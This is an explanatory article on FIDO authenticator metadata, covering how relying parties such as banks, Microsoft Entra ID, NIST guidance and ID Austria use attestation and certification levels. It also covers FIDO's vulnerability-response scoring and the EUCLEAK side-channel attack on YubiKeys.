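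The serial number stops an attacker from replacing a newer metadata file with an older one. Suppose FIDO revokes a model on Tuesday. An attacker who controls the bank's network connection could send the bank Monday's file, which has a valid signature but doesn't include the revocation. If the bank already has Tuesday's file, it will reject Monday's because the serial number is lower. But if the attacker blocks every download from Tuesday on, the bank keeps using Monday's file.

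To notice this, the bank must know how old its file is. Version 3.1 gives a date by which the next file should appear, but that date may be too distant to help. Jayawickrama found dates 10 to 11 months ahead in some sample data. The FIDO Alliance now discourages using that field and plans to remove it. In its place, the header must include the time FIDO issued the file. A server can compare this time with its own clock and raise an alarm if the copy gets too old, though the relying party must choose the limit.

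FIDO's advice on how often to download the file is inconsistent. The specification recommends a daily check for typical applications, but the FIDO Alliance's page for the service suggests a monthly one because the data rarely change. In the forum discussion, Bradley considered monthly downloads sufficient for most sites, except those that reject unknown models. A site that downloads the file monthly could keep accepting a revoked model for up to a month. A daily check reduces that to a day and uses almost no resources when the file hasn't changed, so it seems the better default. It also fits within FIDO's limit, which since May 2026 has been one download an hour from each internet address.

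### Looking up one device

Below is a shortened entry for an invented security key. A real entry has more fields and complete certificates.

```json
{
  "aaguid": "5e1c7a90-3b42-4d6f-8a17-c09be2d4f613",
  "metadataStatement": {
    "description": "Example Key 2",
    "authenticatorVersion": 4,
    "keyProtection": ["hardware", "secure_element"],
    "userVerificationDetails": [
      [{"userVerificationMethod": "passcode_external"},
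       {"userVerificationMethod": "presence_internal"}]
    ],
    "multiDeviceCredentialSupport": "unsupported",
    "attestationRootCertificates": ["MIIC..."]
  },
  "statusReports": [
    {"status": "FIDO_CERTIFIED_L2",
     "effectiveDate": "2024-03-11", "authenticatorVersion": 3},
    {"status": "USER_VERIFICATION_BYPASS",
     "effectiveDate": "2025-06-02", "authenticatorVersion": 3},
    {"status": "UPDATE_AVAILABLE",
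     "effectiveDate": "2025-06-20", "authenticatorVersion": 4},
    {"status": "FIPS140_CERTIFIED_L2", "effectiveDate": "2025-08-04",
     "fipsRevision": 3, "fipsPhysicalSecurityLevel": 3},
    {"status": "FIDO_CERTIFIED_L2",
     "effectiveDate": "2025-09-15", "authenticatorVersion": 4}
  ],
  "timeOfLastStatusChange": "2025-09-15"
}
```

A customer registers this key with a bank that asks for attestation. The bank's server receives the new public key, the AAGUID and a signature made with the attestation key. It finds the entry for the AAGUID in its copy of the file.

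The entry lists a root certificate, so the server requires an attestation signature. Otherwise, software could claim the AAGUID without a signature. The server verifies the signature with the attestation certificate and checks that the certificate chains to the listed root. It also checks that the AAGUID in the certificate matches the one in the message. If every check passes, the bank can treat the device as an Example Key 2.

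The server next reads the device's firmware version, which the manufacturer can include in the attestation certificate. Suppose it is 4, the earliest trustworthy version listed in the metadata statement. The last status report records L2 certification from version 4 onward, with no problem reported since. The server therefore compares L2 certification and a FIPS 140-3 validation at level 2 with the bank's acceptance rules.

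If the firmware version is 3, the signature and certificates are still valid, and the list contains an L2 certification for that version. However, according to the June 2025 report, malware can bypass user verification from version 3 on, and under the metadata statement, versions below 4 are no longer considered trustworthy. A badly written server that only searches the list for the highest certification would accept the key as L2.

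The version check can fail when a customer updates the firmware but the attestation certificate from the factory stays the same. The server will still read the old version number and may distrust a device that its owner has repaired. If the certificate doesn't include a version, the server can't use it to tell whether the firmware has been updated.

### Where a lookup can mislead

A device missing from the metadata file may still be certified. The FIDO Alliance's metadata requirements allow a vendor to earn a certificate and never submit the model to the service, although the Alliance describes the file as the "complete, up-to-date registry of all FIDO certified devices". If the vendor submits the model, the mandatory fields must match what the evaluators saw. A model can also be in the file without a certificate, since the status values include one for uncertified products, so a relying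 party that wants certified devices has to check an entry's status as well as its presence.

New status values create a more serious problem. The FIDO Alliance requires servers to "silently ignore" any value they don't recognize, so that adding one doesn't break older software. If the ignored value reports a favorable result, at worst an agency turns away a device it could have accepted. For example, the list of statuses in Debian's *mds3.py*, a Python file for reading the metadata, ends at L3+ and has no FIPS 140 values, so a server that relied on it would not recognize a valid FIPS grade.

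A server that ignores an unknown warning may keep accepting a product it should reject. In January 2026 the FIDO Alliance added the status `RETIRED`, with which a vendor can declare that relying parties should stop accepting a product, such as a prototype that the final version has replaced. A server built for the May 2025 version will skip this report and keep accepting the prototype. The relying party gets no error message, and its records look normal. A safer rule would ignore an unknown certification but alert an administrator to an unknown warning. Servers could follow this rule only if each report were marked as a certification or a warning in a way that old software could read. The current format has no such marking, because only the specification's text sorts statuses into these groups.

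The system also depends on one signer. Anyone who obtained FIDO's signing key could remove a revocation, raise a model from L1 to L3+ or add a fake manufacturer's root certificate, and every server that downloaded the forged file would accept it. FIDO could revoke the signing certificate, but only after discovering the theft. A single signature still has a large practical advantage, because a server needs only one root certificate to authenticate data from every vendor.

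Dependence on one signer can also cause problems without an attack. FIDO's signing certificate comes from GlobalSign, a commercial certificate authority, and in August 2026 FIDO moved to a new GlobalSign root. The FIDO Alliance (2026) warned in its changelog that servers without the new root would be unable to validate the file. A server that follows the rules would then reject every new file and keep using its old copy, missing any later warnings. On August 31, FIDO added a certificate that links the two roots, so servers that trust only the old one can keep validating new files until March 18, 2029.

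FIDO's certification does not cover the security of keys that a provider copies between devices. A phone may protect a key in an L2 environment, but if the user's passkey provider also copies that key to a laptop and a cloud backup, an attacker can target the least protected copy. A relying party that reads only the certification level will therefore overestimate the protection of such keys. The metadata can indicate that a model allows copying, but for some models the server must also check a flag in the login message that shows whether the particular key is eligible for backup.

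More of these products are entering the file. In September 2026 FIDO changed the service so that credential managers, the apps that store and sync passkeys, could add their metadata. Earlier that year it had added a key protection type called "sync_fabric", apparently for keys held in a provider's syncing system, and allowed products that offer no attestation to be listed without a root certificate. For such a product, the lookup can supply a name and description but no proof that the passkey came from it.

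### Private metadata sources

The FIDO Alliance acknowledges that some high-security organizations will trust only their own policy authorities, and it lets them restrict their servers to metadata from a private source. It calls the public service a baseline for most relying parties. Relying parties can also get metadata directly from vendors, or compare FIDO's entry for a device with a third party's database, for instance to check whether the device meets a particular industry's rules.

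Yubico suggests that an organization allowing only a few models could build its own BLOB containing just those. A defense ministry that issues three models of security key might take their entries from the public file, add the results of its own tests and sign the new file with its own key. Its login servers would then reject every other model. Yubico's server library accepts a file from another source, so the ministry wouldn't need to write new lookup software.

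With a private file, the ministry no longer depends on FIDO's signature or on each vendor's decision to list a product. But it has to watch for newly discovered flaws, update the status reports and publish a new file quickly, which FIDO otherwise does for everyone. A private file that nobody maintains may be more dangerous than the public one. The ministry could reduce this risk by importing FIDO's warnings automatically while choosing which models to include. It would still have to trust the vendors' descriptions and the laboratories' findings unless it repeated the tests, because a new signature doesn't improve the evidence in the file.

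## How relying parties decide which devices to accept

FIDO grades authenticators, but each relying party decides which ones to accept. Some websites accept anything that can complete a login, while Austria's state login system requires L2 certification for security keys. A stricter rule gives a relying party more assurance about the devices it accepts but excludes people whose devices may be just as safe.

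### Four kinds of rule

The simplest rule is to accept every authenticator. The server stores the new public key without requesting attestation, so it has no reliable information about the device. Users are still protected from phishing, because that protection works without identifying the authenticator model. This may be enough for a site whose main goal is to replace passwords.

A relying party can also accept or reject models by AAGUID. An allow list permits only the listed models, which suits an employer that buys the same two or three keys for all its staff. A block list permits every model except those listed, but it does little unless the relying party also requires attestation, since a blocked model can otherwise register under a false AAGUID.

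A property rule requires a device to behave in certain ways, such as keeping its keys in hardware or never copying them, so new models can qualify without anyone updating a list. For example, OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for members of Trusted Access for Cyber, its access program for cybersecurity work, according to a notice on Yubico's *ID Austria* page. The weakness is that vendors describe these properties themselves, and how carefully anyone has checked the description depends on the model's certification.

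A relying party that sets a minimum level leaves that judgment to FIDO and accepts every model certified at, say, L2 or above. FIDO Alliance's *Enhancing compliance and user experience with major updates to the FIDO Metadata* recommends the metadata for this purpose to regulated industries and organizations with sensitive data. A minimum level is easy to maintain because the relying party doesn't have to keep a list of models or assess hardware itself. However, this policy has the same weaknesses as the levels, such as the lack of a penetration test at L2.

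### A sample policy applied to three devices

A bank could combine these rules as follows:

1. Customers may use any passkey to log in, see their balance and pay people they have paid before.
2. To pay someone new or send more than €5,000, a customer needs a device with a valid attestation and a current level of L2, L3 or L3+.
3. If the metadata contain an unresolved security warning about a device, the bank treats it as having no level.
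4. The bank refuses any device whose attestation identifies it as a revoked model.

Rule 2 names the accepted levels so that the bank has to make its own decision about L1+ instead of relying on FIDO's ranking.

The three devices below are real. Their status comes from the *FIDO2 MDS Viewer*, a website from the security key maker Token2 that displays FIDO's metadata. The newest entry in the copy used here is dated April 25, 2026. The example assumes that each device sends a valid attestation, that any certificate covers its firmware and that the metadata contain no unresolved warnings.

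| Device | Status | Everyday use | New payees and large payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swissbit iShield Key 2 | L2 | Accepted | Accepted |
| Nitrokey 3A Mini | L1 | Accepted | Refused |
| TruU Windows Authenticator | Revoked | Refused | Refused |

Whether the bank accepts the Swissbit key for large payments depends on the date. In the May 31, 2025 copy of Token2's *FIDO2 MDS Viewer*, the same AAGUID was still at L1, so the bank would have refused the key. A customer who registered the key at that time benefits from the new certificate only if the bank kept the AAGUID and looks it up again, and only if the certificate covers the key's older firmware.

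The Nitrokey fails rule 2 because it has no L2 certificate. The lack of a certificate doesn't show that the device's keys are easy to steal, but the bank treats missing evidence as a reason to refuse. That is sensible for a large payment to a stranger, though it may annoy a customer whose device is secure.

FIDO's metadata contain a second, uncertified TruU model that has the same name but is not revoked, so the bank has to compare AAGUIDs rather than names. Rule 4 also has a gap, because the owner of a revoked device could use software that strips the attestation and then register under rule 1 as an unknown device. The bank could close this gap by requiring attestation for everyday logins too, but it would then turn away most customers who keep their passkeys on a phone.

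### Microsoft Entra ID

In Microsoft Entra ID, which many organizations use to manage employee logins, an administrator sets the rules in *passkey profiles*, each of which applies to chosen groups of employees. According to Microsoft, the administrator can choose whether to enforce attestation, whether to allow synced passkeys, device-bound passkeys (which stay on one device) or both, and which AAGUIDs to allow or block. In Microsoft's example, IT administrators, executives and engineers must use device-bound passkeys with attestation, while staff in human resources and sales may use either type without attestation.

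When an administrator enforces attestation, Entra can check a passkey's make and model against trusted metadata. Microsoft warns that without attestation, Entra "can't guarantee any attribute about a passkey", including whether it is synced. It therefore advises administrators to treat AAGUID lists in that case as a guide, not a strict security control. Entra was due to start accepting passkeys with an attestation type of "none" in November 2025 where attestation is not enforced, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Important Change Coming for Entra ID Passkeys in November 2025* (2025).

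Entra checks attestation only at registration, so an employee who registered an unattested passkey before the administrator turned on enforcement can keep using it. But Entra applies AAGUID restrictions at every login, so removing a model from the allow list locks out everyone who relies on it.

Overlapping groups can also weaken a strict profile. If several profiles apply to an employee, a passkey needs to satisfy only one. An engineer who also belongs to the sales group can therefore register a synced passkey under the sales profile, even though the engineering profile forbids it.

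None of these settings lets an administrator require a minimum FIDO level. In a 2024 version of its requirements for security key vendors, Microsoft accepted FIDO2 certification at any level. An administrator who wants only L2 keys would have to look up the L2 models, enter their AAGUIDs and keep the list current. Microsoft loads FIDO's metadata once a month, so Entra can take up to four weeks to recognize a newly listed key.

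Enforcing attestation excludes even one of Microsoft's own products. Microsoft (2026) explains that employees can't register Entra passkeys stored in Windows Hello, the authenticator built into Windows, under a profile that enforces attestation, because these passkeys don't support it. Employees can instead use the Microsoft Authenticator app on a phone, but its attestation depends on services run by Apple and Google. Microsoft notes that employees can't register the app under such a profile during an outage of those services.

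### The 2025 NIST guideline

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the rules for logging in to federal agencies' systems in SP 800-63B. The current revision, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), defines three Authentication Assurance Levels (AALs). They describe the whole login process, whereas FIDO's levels describe a device. A password alone can satisfy AAL1. AAL2 requires two factors, and the agency must offer at least one phishing-resistant option. At AAL3, the login must resist phishing, and the private key must stay in an isolated environment protected by hardware. The authenticator also needs FIPS 140 validation at level 1 or higher. Synced passkeys can reach AAL2 but not AAL3, because syncing requires a key that can leave the device.

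These rules concern an authenticator's properties, so an agency can apply them only if it knows what kind of authenticator is being used. NIST says the agency needs "a reliable basis for evaluating the characteristics of the authenticator" and gives a signed attestation as an example. An agency that issues security keys itself may already know enough from its own records.

NIST recommends, but does not require, that agencies use attestation for systems used by federal employees and contractors. For other systems, agencies may use it as one input to a risk-based decision. On services for the general public, NIST advises agencies not to block synced passkeys that lack an attestation. Few consumer products offer attestation, and people whose passkeys are rejected are likely to end up with a weaker login method, such as a code sent to their phone, which a fake website can trick them into giving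 away. If an attestation is available, NIST still recommends using it to decide how much to trust the passkey.

This argument rests on comparing the synced passkey with the login method people would otherwise use. A passkey on an unknown phone may be weaker than an L2 security key, but if few of a site's users own such a key, most will log in with text-message codes when the site requires one.

### How often websites require attestation

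*A Security and Usability Analysis of Local Attacks Against FIDO2* (Yadav and Seamons, 2023) examined ten popular services that accepted security keys. Boxcryptor and Dropbox, which both handled users' files, required attestation. Facebook, GitHub, Twitter, Cloudflare, Basecamp, Login.gov, Shopify and 1Password did not. Login.gov is a US government login service for the public, so its choice matches NIST's later advice.

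In the same study, the researchers built a malicious browser extension that waits until a user registers a security key and then substitutes the attacker's key. If the site doesn't require attestation, the attacker's key can be software, which makes the attack easy to automate. If the site does require it, the attacker needs a real security key, a way to relay messages to it and perhaps a machine to press its button. Attestation makes the attack more expensive but doesn't stop it, because the attacker can buy the same approved model as the victim.

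Ten well-known services are too few to estimate a rate for the whole web, and some may have changed their rules since. *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (Bhardwaj and Sastry, 2026) surveyed the 100,000 most popular sites and found passkey support on 11.3% of those it could scan. It did not measure attestation, because a server asks for attestation when a user registers a passkey, and the survey's software examined login pages without creating accounts.

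The survey does show that many sites accept logins for which they can't request attestation. About 75% of the sites it counted as supporting passkeys offered Google sign-in. When a customer logs in to a shop through Google, the shop receives only Google's confirmation of who the customer is. It can't see whether the customer used a passkey or a password, or which device held the passkey. Google makes any decision about attestation for those logins.

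### Why consumer sites mostly skip attestation

Synced passkeys are the biggest obstacle to requiring attestation. According to Microsoft, they do not support it, and recent iPhones and most Android phones have a built-in service for syncing passkeys. A shop that required attestation would turn away customers who had followed their phone's instructions, and most of them would not know why.

Attestation is also a poor fit for synced passkeys in principle, because it covers only the device that created the passkey, not its later copies. To give the shop useful assurance, the passkey provider would have to vouch for its entire syncing system, including how users who lose their devices regain access. NIST identifies that recovery process as a potential weakness.

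Attestation also reduces privacy, even when 100,000 devices share a key, because the site learns the make and model of the user's device. Most shops don't need to know this. If only 50 members of a discussion forum use a certain model, knowing that an anonymous member uses it narrows down who that member might be.

Shops also risk losing customers by rejecting devices. Someone who can't register a passkey may go back to a password or give up on the purchase. If a shop tightens its rules later, it may lock out people who have used the same device for years. The security benefit is small by comparison, since criminals who want to break into many shopping accounts will usually find it easier to steal passwords than to attack individual authenticators.

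Consumer sites can still use metadata to show users, on a settings page, where each passkey is stored. A separate FIDO service supplies the passkey providers' names and logos. In September 2026, the FIDO Alliance said it would work with the maintainers of a community list of AAGUIDs to move their entries into its official metadata service. Unsigned AAGUIDs are sufficient for this use because a user who sends a false one will usually only see the wrong logo.

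### ID Austria's minimum level

ID Austria, the Austrian state's electronic identity system, is open to the general public but still sets a minimum certification level for the security keys people use to confirm their identity. A-Trust, the company that decides which keys work, is allowed to accept only those with L2 certification "due to legal requirements", according to its *FIDO Tokens*. This strict rule does less harm than it would in a shop because people without an approved key can use a smartphone instead.

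In June 2023, an information sheet from the Austrian bank BAWAG (2023) listed keys compatible with ID Austria from GoTrust, TrustKey and Yubico, priced between €30 and €70. A-Trust's list has since grown to 15 models from five makers, adding Swissbit and Thales. YubiKeys qualify only from firmware version 5.7. FIDO's metadata contain several models called "YubiKey 5 Series with NFC", the older ones at L1 and the newer ones at L2, so ID Austria can accept one key and reject another with the same name.

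Even an L2 certificate doesn't guarantee immediate acceptance. Token2 received L2 certification for its PIN+ keys in January 2025, but says they did not work with ID Austria until June, after a manual approval. A-Trust's list still didn't mention them in August 2026. ID Austria seems to require both a minimum certification level and a place on a list of recognized models.

### How many models reach each level

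The number of models that meet such a minimum has grown quickly. On May 31, 2025, Token2's viewer showed 134 models at L1, 54 at L2 and none higher. By late April 2026, Token2 listed 157 at L1, 101 at L2, one at L3+ and none at L1+ or L3.

These figures count entries in the metadata, and one product line can have many entries. Yubico accounts for 62 of the 101 models at L2, partly because it lists consumer, enterprise and FIPS versions separately. Between the two dates, the number of L2 models from other brands rose from 16 to 39, and the number of those brands rose from 8 to 14.

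The single L3+ entry is a USB security key from the chipmaker Infineon. Eviden also has an L3+ certificate, for its software for smart cards and similar devices, but Token2's viewer does not list that product at L3+, so the count omits at least one certificate. Eviden (2025) calls its certificate the world's first at L3+ for version 2.1 of the protocol between authenticators and computers. The FIDO Alliance had earlier named Germany's Federal Office for Information Security as the first organization to reach L3+.

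Eviden's software and Infineon's own product both run on Infineon's Secora ID V2 chip platform, according to Biometric Update's *Infineon gains FIDO Level 3+ certification on Secora ID V2 platform*. A relying party that required L3+ in 2026 would have had very few products to choose from, and the two commercial ones depend on the same chip design. An L2 minimum leaves far more choice, though more than half of the models come from one company.

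### Who gets shut out

Critics object that minimum levels exclude small manufacturers and open-source projects, whose products may be as secure as the certified ones. Nitrokey, a German company that makes security keys with open-source firmware, is the best-known case. FIDO's metadata list its Nitrokey 3A Mini at L1, so that key doesn't qualify for ID Austria. Three other open-source designs, Solo, OnlyKey and Google's OpenSK, were also at L1 in April 2026.

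Part of the complaint is about cost, because an evaluation doesn't get cheaper for a manufacturer that sells few keys. If an L2 evaluation cost €40,000 in fees and staff time (an invented figure), it would add €20 to the price of each key for a company that sells 2,000, but only two cents for a company that sells two million. Keys sell for €30 to €70 in shops, so an extra €20 could decide whether a product is viable.

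Because FIDO's L2 evaluation relies on design documents, a manufacturer gets little credit for publishing source code that outsiders can search for mistakes. This is a fair criticism of L2, but published code can't fully replace an evaluation. Competent reviewers may never have read it, and customers can't easily confirm that the key they bought runs the same code.

A-Trust replies that the law requires L2, but does not name the law or defend the requirement on security grounds. Rae Rivera, the FIDO Alliance's certification director, defended the higher levels by arguing that "at each higher level, there's less risk of a vulnerability" and that governments and regulated industries often have more sensitive uses to protect. A post about ID Austria's refusal on Nitrokey's support forum similarly described L2 as "not a bureaucratic formality" but a thorough technical evaluation. That overstates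 the thoroughness of a document review, but L2 does involve an independent laboratory.

The metadata suggest that small companies can reach L2. Token2 did, and six more brands followed within a year. Lack of money also can't be the only reason for staying at L1, since Google's Titan Security Key v2 was at that level too. Still, none of the four open-source designs had moved above L1 by April 2026. Open-source designs may face particular difficulties, such as frequent firmware changes that each need a new evaluation, or their makers may have seen too little demand to justify the effort, but the metadata don't show which explanation is right.

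A relying party that sets its own rules could accept other evidence from such a manufacturer, such as a published penetration test by a respected laboratory. A-Trust says it does not have this freedom. A legal minimum protects it from pressure to make exceptions for favored vendors, but would also force it to refuse an L1 key even if its own experts were convinced the key was secure.

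## What happens when a certified device turns out to be flawed

Researchers sometimes find a serious flaw in an authenticator model that FIDO has certified and people already use. Relying parties then have to decide whether to keep accepting the model, and the vendor has to decide whether to fix it. The FIDO Alliance's certification policy, last revised in October 2025, governs the vendor's response. The vendor's obligations depend on how hard the flaw is to exploit and on the level of the certificate, but not on how many people use the device.

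### Triage

Vendors, laboratories and outside researchers can report a flaw to FIDO's Security Secretariat, whose staff also review evaluations. The secretariat first gives the flaw a color, which determines how quickly FIDO must examine it.

| Color | Meaning | Time to inform the laboratories | Further time to score the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Attacks are under way, or people with limited skill and common tools can attack many devices | 72 hours | 3 business days |
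| Amber | The flaw will probably lead to an attack that scales | 3 business days | 5 business days |
| Green | An attack is unlikely or would not scale | 5 business days | 14 business days |
| White | The flaw is outside the scope of FIDO's specifications | Monthly bulletin | No score |

An attack *scales* if it can hit many devices with little extra effort, as malware that works on every phone of one model can. An attack that requires stealing each device does not scale. At L1 and L2, scale affects only the color. The score that follows measures only difficulty.

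### Scoring the attack

FIDO's staff and the accredited laboratories next calculate the flaw's attack potential. For L1 and L2, they use a table from the Common Criteria evaluation method, choosing one value for each of five factors and adding up the values.

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day: 0; 1 week: 1; 2 weeks: 2; 1 month: 4; 2 months: 7; 3 months: 10; 4 months: 13; 5 months: 15; 6 months: 17; longer: 19 |
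| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialized 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

A total of 0 to 9 is "Basic", 10 to 13 "Enhanced-Basic", 14 to 19 "Moderate", 20 to 24 "High", and 25 or more "Beyond High". A low score is bad for the vendor because it means the attack is easy.

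In one of the policy's examples, an expert (6) with specialized equipment (4) exploits a flaw in less than a day (0), using public knowledge (0) and unlimited access to the device (0). The total is 10, so the attack potential is Enhanced-Basic.

### What the vendor has to do

The secretariat sends the vendor a notice with the type of flaw and its score. The vendor must acknowledge the notice within 5 business days for a Basic score, 15 for Enhanced-Basic, 30 for Moderate and 60 for High. The table below shows the deadlines for corrective action, counted from the notice.

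| Attack potential | L1 | L2 | L3 | L3+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| Enhanced-Basic | No action required | 150 days | 150 days | 150 days |
| Moderate | No action required | No action required | 365 days | 365 days |
| High | No action required | No action required | No action required | 365 days |
| Beyond High | No action required | No action required | No action required | No action required |

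The flaw in the policy's example would therefore require action within 150 days at L2 and none at L1. A product can hold certificates at both levels, so FIDO could suspend its L2 certificate over a flaw without affecting its L1 certificate. The vendor could also ask FIDO to downgrade the product from L2 to L1, where the same flaw is acceptable.

If the attack in the example took a month instead of a day, the total would rise to 14, which is Moderate, and neither certificate would require a fix. Such an attack doesn't contradict an L1 or L2 certificate, because FIDO never certified those devices to withstand a month of work by an expert with specialized equipment. But these two levels cover almost every model in the metadata, and at both of them even a real, public attack never forces a fix if it is hard enough to carry out.

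The columns for L3 and L3+ are provisional. According to a note in the policy, the response process is "only relevant to Level 1 and Level 2" in the current version, and later versions may change the deadlines for higher levels. L1+ has its own scoring scale, which puts the easiest attacks in a category named "No Rating". The L1+ table has no deadline for that category, apparently because of an oversight.

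"Corrective action" only requires the vendor to file, by the deadline, an application to certify a corrected version, a request to revoke the old certificate or a dispute over the score. A vendor who corrects the product must give FIDO a plan for releasing the new version, but FIDO does not monitor or enforce these plans.

If the vendor files nothing, FIDO suspends the certificate and revokes it after another 180 days. Suppose a researcher reports the example flaw in an L2 security key on March 2, 2026, and the secretariat triages it as green. FIDO has until March 27 to calculate the score. If the vendor receives the notice on March 30, acknowledges it and then does nothing, FIDO suspends the certificate around August 27 and revokes it around February 23, 2027, almost a year after the report. A vendor can regain a suspended certificate by having a corrected version certified, but revocation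 is permanent.

### How suspension appears in the metadata

When a certificate's state changes, the secretariat is supposed to update the model's metadata entry, if the vendor submitted one. But the FIDO Alliance's May 2025 list of status values has none for suspension, and neither the list nor the policy names a substitute. `NOT_FIDO_CERTIFIED` would be misleading because the model still has a certificate. A security warning such as `USER_VERIFICATION_BYPASS` could describe the flaw but not the suspension, and it wouldn't fit a vendor suspended for breaking an administrative rule.

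A bank's server may therefore be unable to tell a suspended L2 device from one in good standing. A person might find the suspension in the public list of certified products on FIDO's website, but login servers rely on the metadata. This matters most when a flaw is unfixed, since a suspension can last six months and begins only after the vendor has missed a deadline.

Revocation has a matching status value, but the word has different meanings in the two documents. In the metadata, `REVOKED` means that nobody should trust the model and that relying parties should reject new registrations. Under the certification policy, FIDO can revoke a certificate for much milder reasons, including a trademark violation or the vendor's own request. If a vendor responsibly withdraws an outdated certificate, websites might turn away its customers, so the vendor has a reason to keep the certificate. FIDO could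 avoid this by using separate statuses for "no longer certified" and "do not trust".

Unless a status report appears in the metadata, relying parties depend on researchers and vendors to tell them about a flaw. The FIDO secretariat never tells anyone outside its own staff which vendors or products a flaw affects, and it needs the vendor's approval to share even an anonymized description. Secrecy is sensible while a vendor prepares a fix, but the policy has no later stage at which FIDO publishes the score or the outcome.

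### Certifying the corrected version

A certificate covers the product as FIDO evaluated it, so a vendor who changes anything inside the authenticator's boundary must report the change. The secretariat reads the vendor's description and puts the change in one of three categories:

- **Derivative certification** is for changes with no effect on the security requirements, such as a new name or a fix to an ordinary feature. FIDO adds a note to the existing certificate.
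- **Delta certification** is for minor changes, such as a bug fix that indirectly involves a security feature. The laboratory (or the secretariat at L1) examines only what changed.
- **Recertification** is for major changes, such as a different cryptographic algorithm or a new countermeasure. The evaluators review the whole product again, reusing earlier results where they can, and FIDO issues a new certificate.

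Fixing a serious flaw often means adding a countermeasure, which the policy gives as an example of a major change. But the policy also directs suspended vendors to the delta process, so the secretariat has to decide case by case how fully to review a fix. A quicker review gets the fix to customers sooner but is more likely to miss a mistake in it.

### The EUCLEAK attack

In September 2024, *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed how to extract private keys from the YubiKey 5 Series. The flaw was in the device's security chip, the strongest point of the certification system, made by the German manufacturer Infineon. Roche works at NinjaLab, a French company that tests security chips.

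FIDO security keys commonly sign with an algorithm named ECDSA. Each ECDSA signature uses a new secret number, and anyone who learns the number for one signature can calculate the private key. In Infineon's cryptographic library, which performs these calculations on the chip, the time taken by one step varied slightly with the secret number. A probe held close to the chip could pick up this timing from its electromagnetic radiation. This is a side-channel attack, and it exploits the same kind of leak as the PIN check that stops at the first wrong digit.

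The attacker needs physical access to the security key for a few minutes, with its plastic case open. Roche's analysis of the measurements took about a day, though more engineering could have brought it under an hour. The equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. For the YubiKey, Roche also used an oscilloscope that cost about €30,000 more, but considered the cheaper one sufficient. The attacker may also need the user's password or PIN if the website requires one. To go unnoticed, the attacker must then close the case so that it looks unopened and return the key, a problem Roche did not study.

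The attacker gets a working copy of the victim's login key for one account and can use it until the victim removes that key from the account. Still, both Roche and Yubico advised people to keep using their security keys. Phishing is a far more common danger than an attack that requires stealing the device and measuring it with an oscilloscope, and affected devices protect against phishing as well as before.

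The flaw had been in Infineon's products for at least 14 years. By Roche's count, the chips and the vulnerable part of the library went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations between 2010 and 2024. Those for Trusted Platform Modules were at AVA_VAN.4, the minimum for L3+, and the rest were at AVA_VAN.5. Requiring FIDO's highest level would therefore not have excluded devices with this flaw.

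The eighty evaluations were not eighty independent chances to find the mistake. Many covered new versions of the same chips and library, and evaluators commonly reuse earlier results for parts that haven't changed. If the first laboratory judged the calculation safe, later ones had little reason to check it again.

### How the vendors responded

On April 19, 2024, NinjaLab told Infineon, the security key makers Yubico and Feitian, and the French and German cybersecurity agencies about the flaw. Yubico was already replacing Infineon's library with its own and released the new firmware, version 5.7, in May. Infineon reported a working patch in July. When NinjaLab last updated its summary of the attack, the patch had not, to its knowledge, passed a Common Criteria evaluation.

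Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024) lists affected products including the YubiKey 5 Series, its FIPS and CSPN versions (CSPN is a French security certificate) and the cheaper Security Key Series, all with firmware before 5.7. It also lists the YubiKey Bio, which reads fingerprints, with firmware before 5.7.2, and the YubiHSM 2, which protects keys for servers, with firmware before 2.4.0.

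Owners can't install the new firmware on an old key. Yubico blocks updates because attackers could exploit an update mechanism. The company rated the flaw as moderate, with a severity of 4.9 out of 10, and did not offer a replacement program. It advised customers to keep control of their keys and to remove lost ones from their accounts promptly. That advice is reasonable for most people, but a journalist or official who might be a target has to buy a new key or accept the risk.

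Swissbit, whose iShield keys used the same library, issued a blunter warning. Its *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* gave the flaw the same rating but told possible targets of nation-states to stop using the affected keys for passwordless login. Swissbit fixed new keys in October 2024 but could not patch those already sold. Feitian told NinjaLab that none of its current products were affected. The old Feitian smart card on which Roche developed the attack was no longer for sale.

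US agencies faced a further delay because the corrected YubiKeys needed a new FIPS validation, which Yubico described as in process in September 2024. NIST's *Certificate #5291*, for a newer YubiKey 5 module, dates from May 2026, more than 20 months after the attack became public. The certificate lists "non-invasive security", the FIPS 140-3 category for side-channel attacks, as not applicable, so it provides no evidence about whether the new library resists attacks like EUCLEAK. According to Yubico's *YubiKey 5 FIPS Series Features*, organizations can keep keys validated under the older FIPS 140-2 in existing deployments even after that validation expires, so an agency can follow the rules while its staff carry vulnerable keys.

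### What the attack means for attestation

A YubiKey also holds an attestation key, which EUCLEAK can extract. Yubico warned that an attacker could use that key to make a fraudulent YubiKey whose attestations are valid, and so bypass an organization's list of accepted models.

This version of the attack is easier in one respect, because the attestation key is the same across a batch. An attacker can buy a device from that batch and take as long as necessary to copy the key, whereas copying a victim's login key requires getting hold of the victim's device and returning it.

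Yubico suggested that organizations relying on attestation could ask for a second proof from another YubiKey function, one that signs with RSA, an algorithm the flaw does not affect. That may work for an employer that controls its own login system. A website that receives only the FIDO login cannot do this, so it must either accept the risk of fakes or reject the old models.

### Scoring EUCLEAK

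FIDO has not published a score for EUCLEAK. The table below only illustrates how the L1 and L2 method might apply to two attackers, one who works from Roche's paper and one who has to discover the flaw.

| Factor | Repeating the published attack | Discovering it |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to one week: 1 | More than six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
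| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialized: 4 | Specialized: 4 |
| Total | 12 (Enhanced-Basic) | 30 (Beyond High) |

On the first reading, the vendor of an L2 device must act within 150 days, while on the second it doesn't even have to reply. The Common Criteria method counts the time needed both to find a flaw and to exploit it, but FIDO's worked example mentions only how quickly someone could exploit it. If discovery counts, even a month of work would bring the total to 15, a Moderate rating that requires no fix. Roche's project took two years, though with long pauses.

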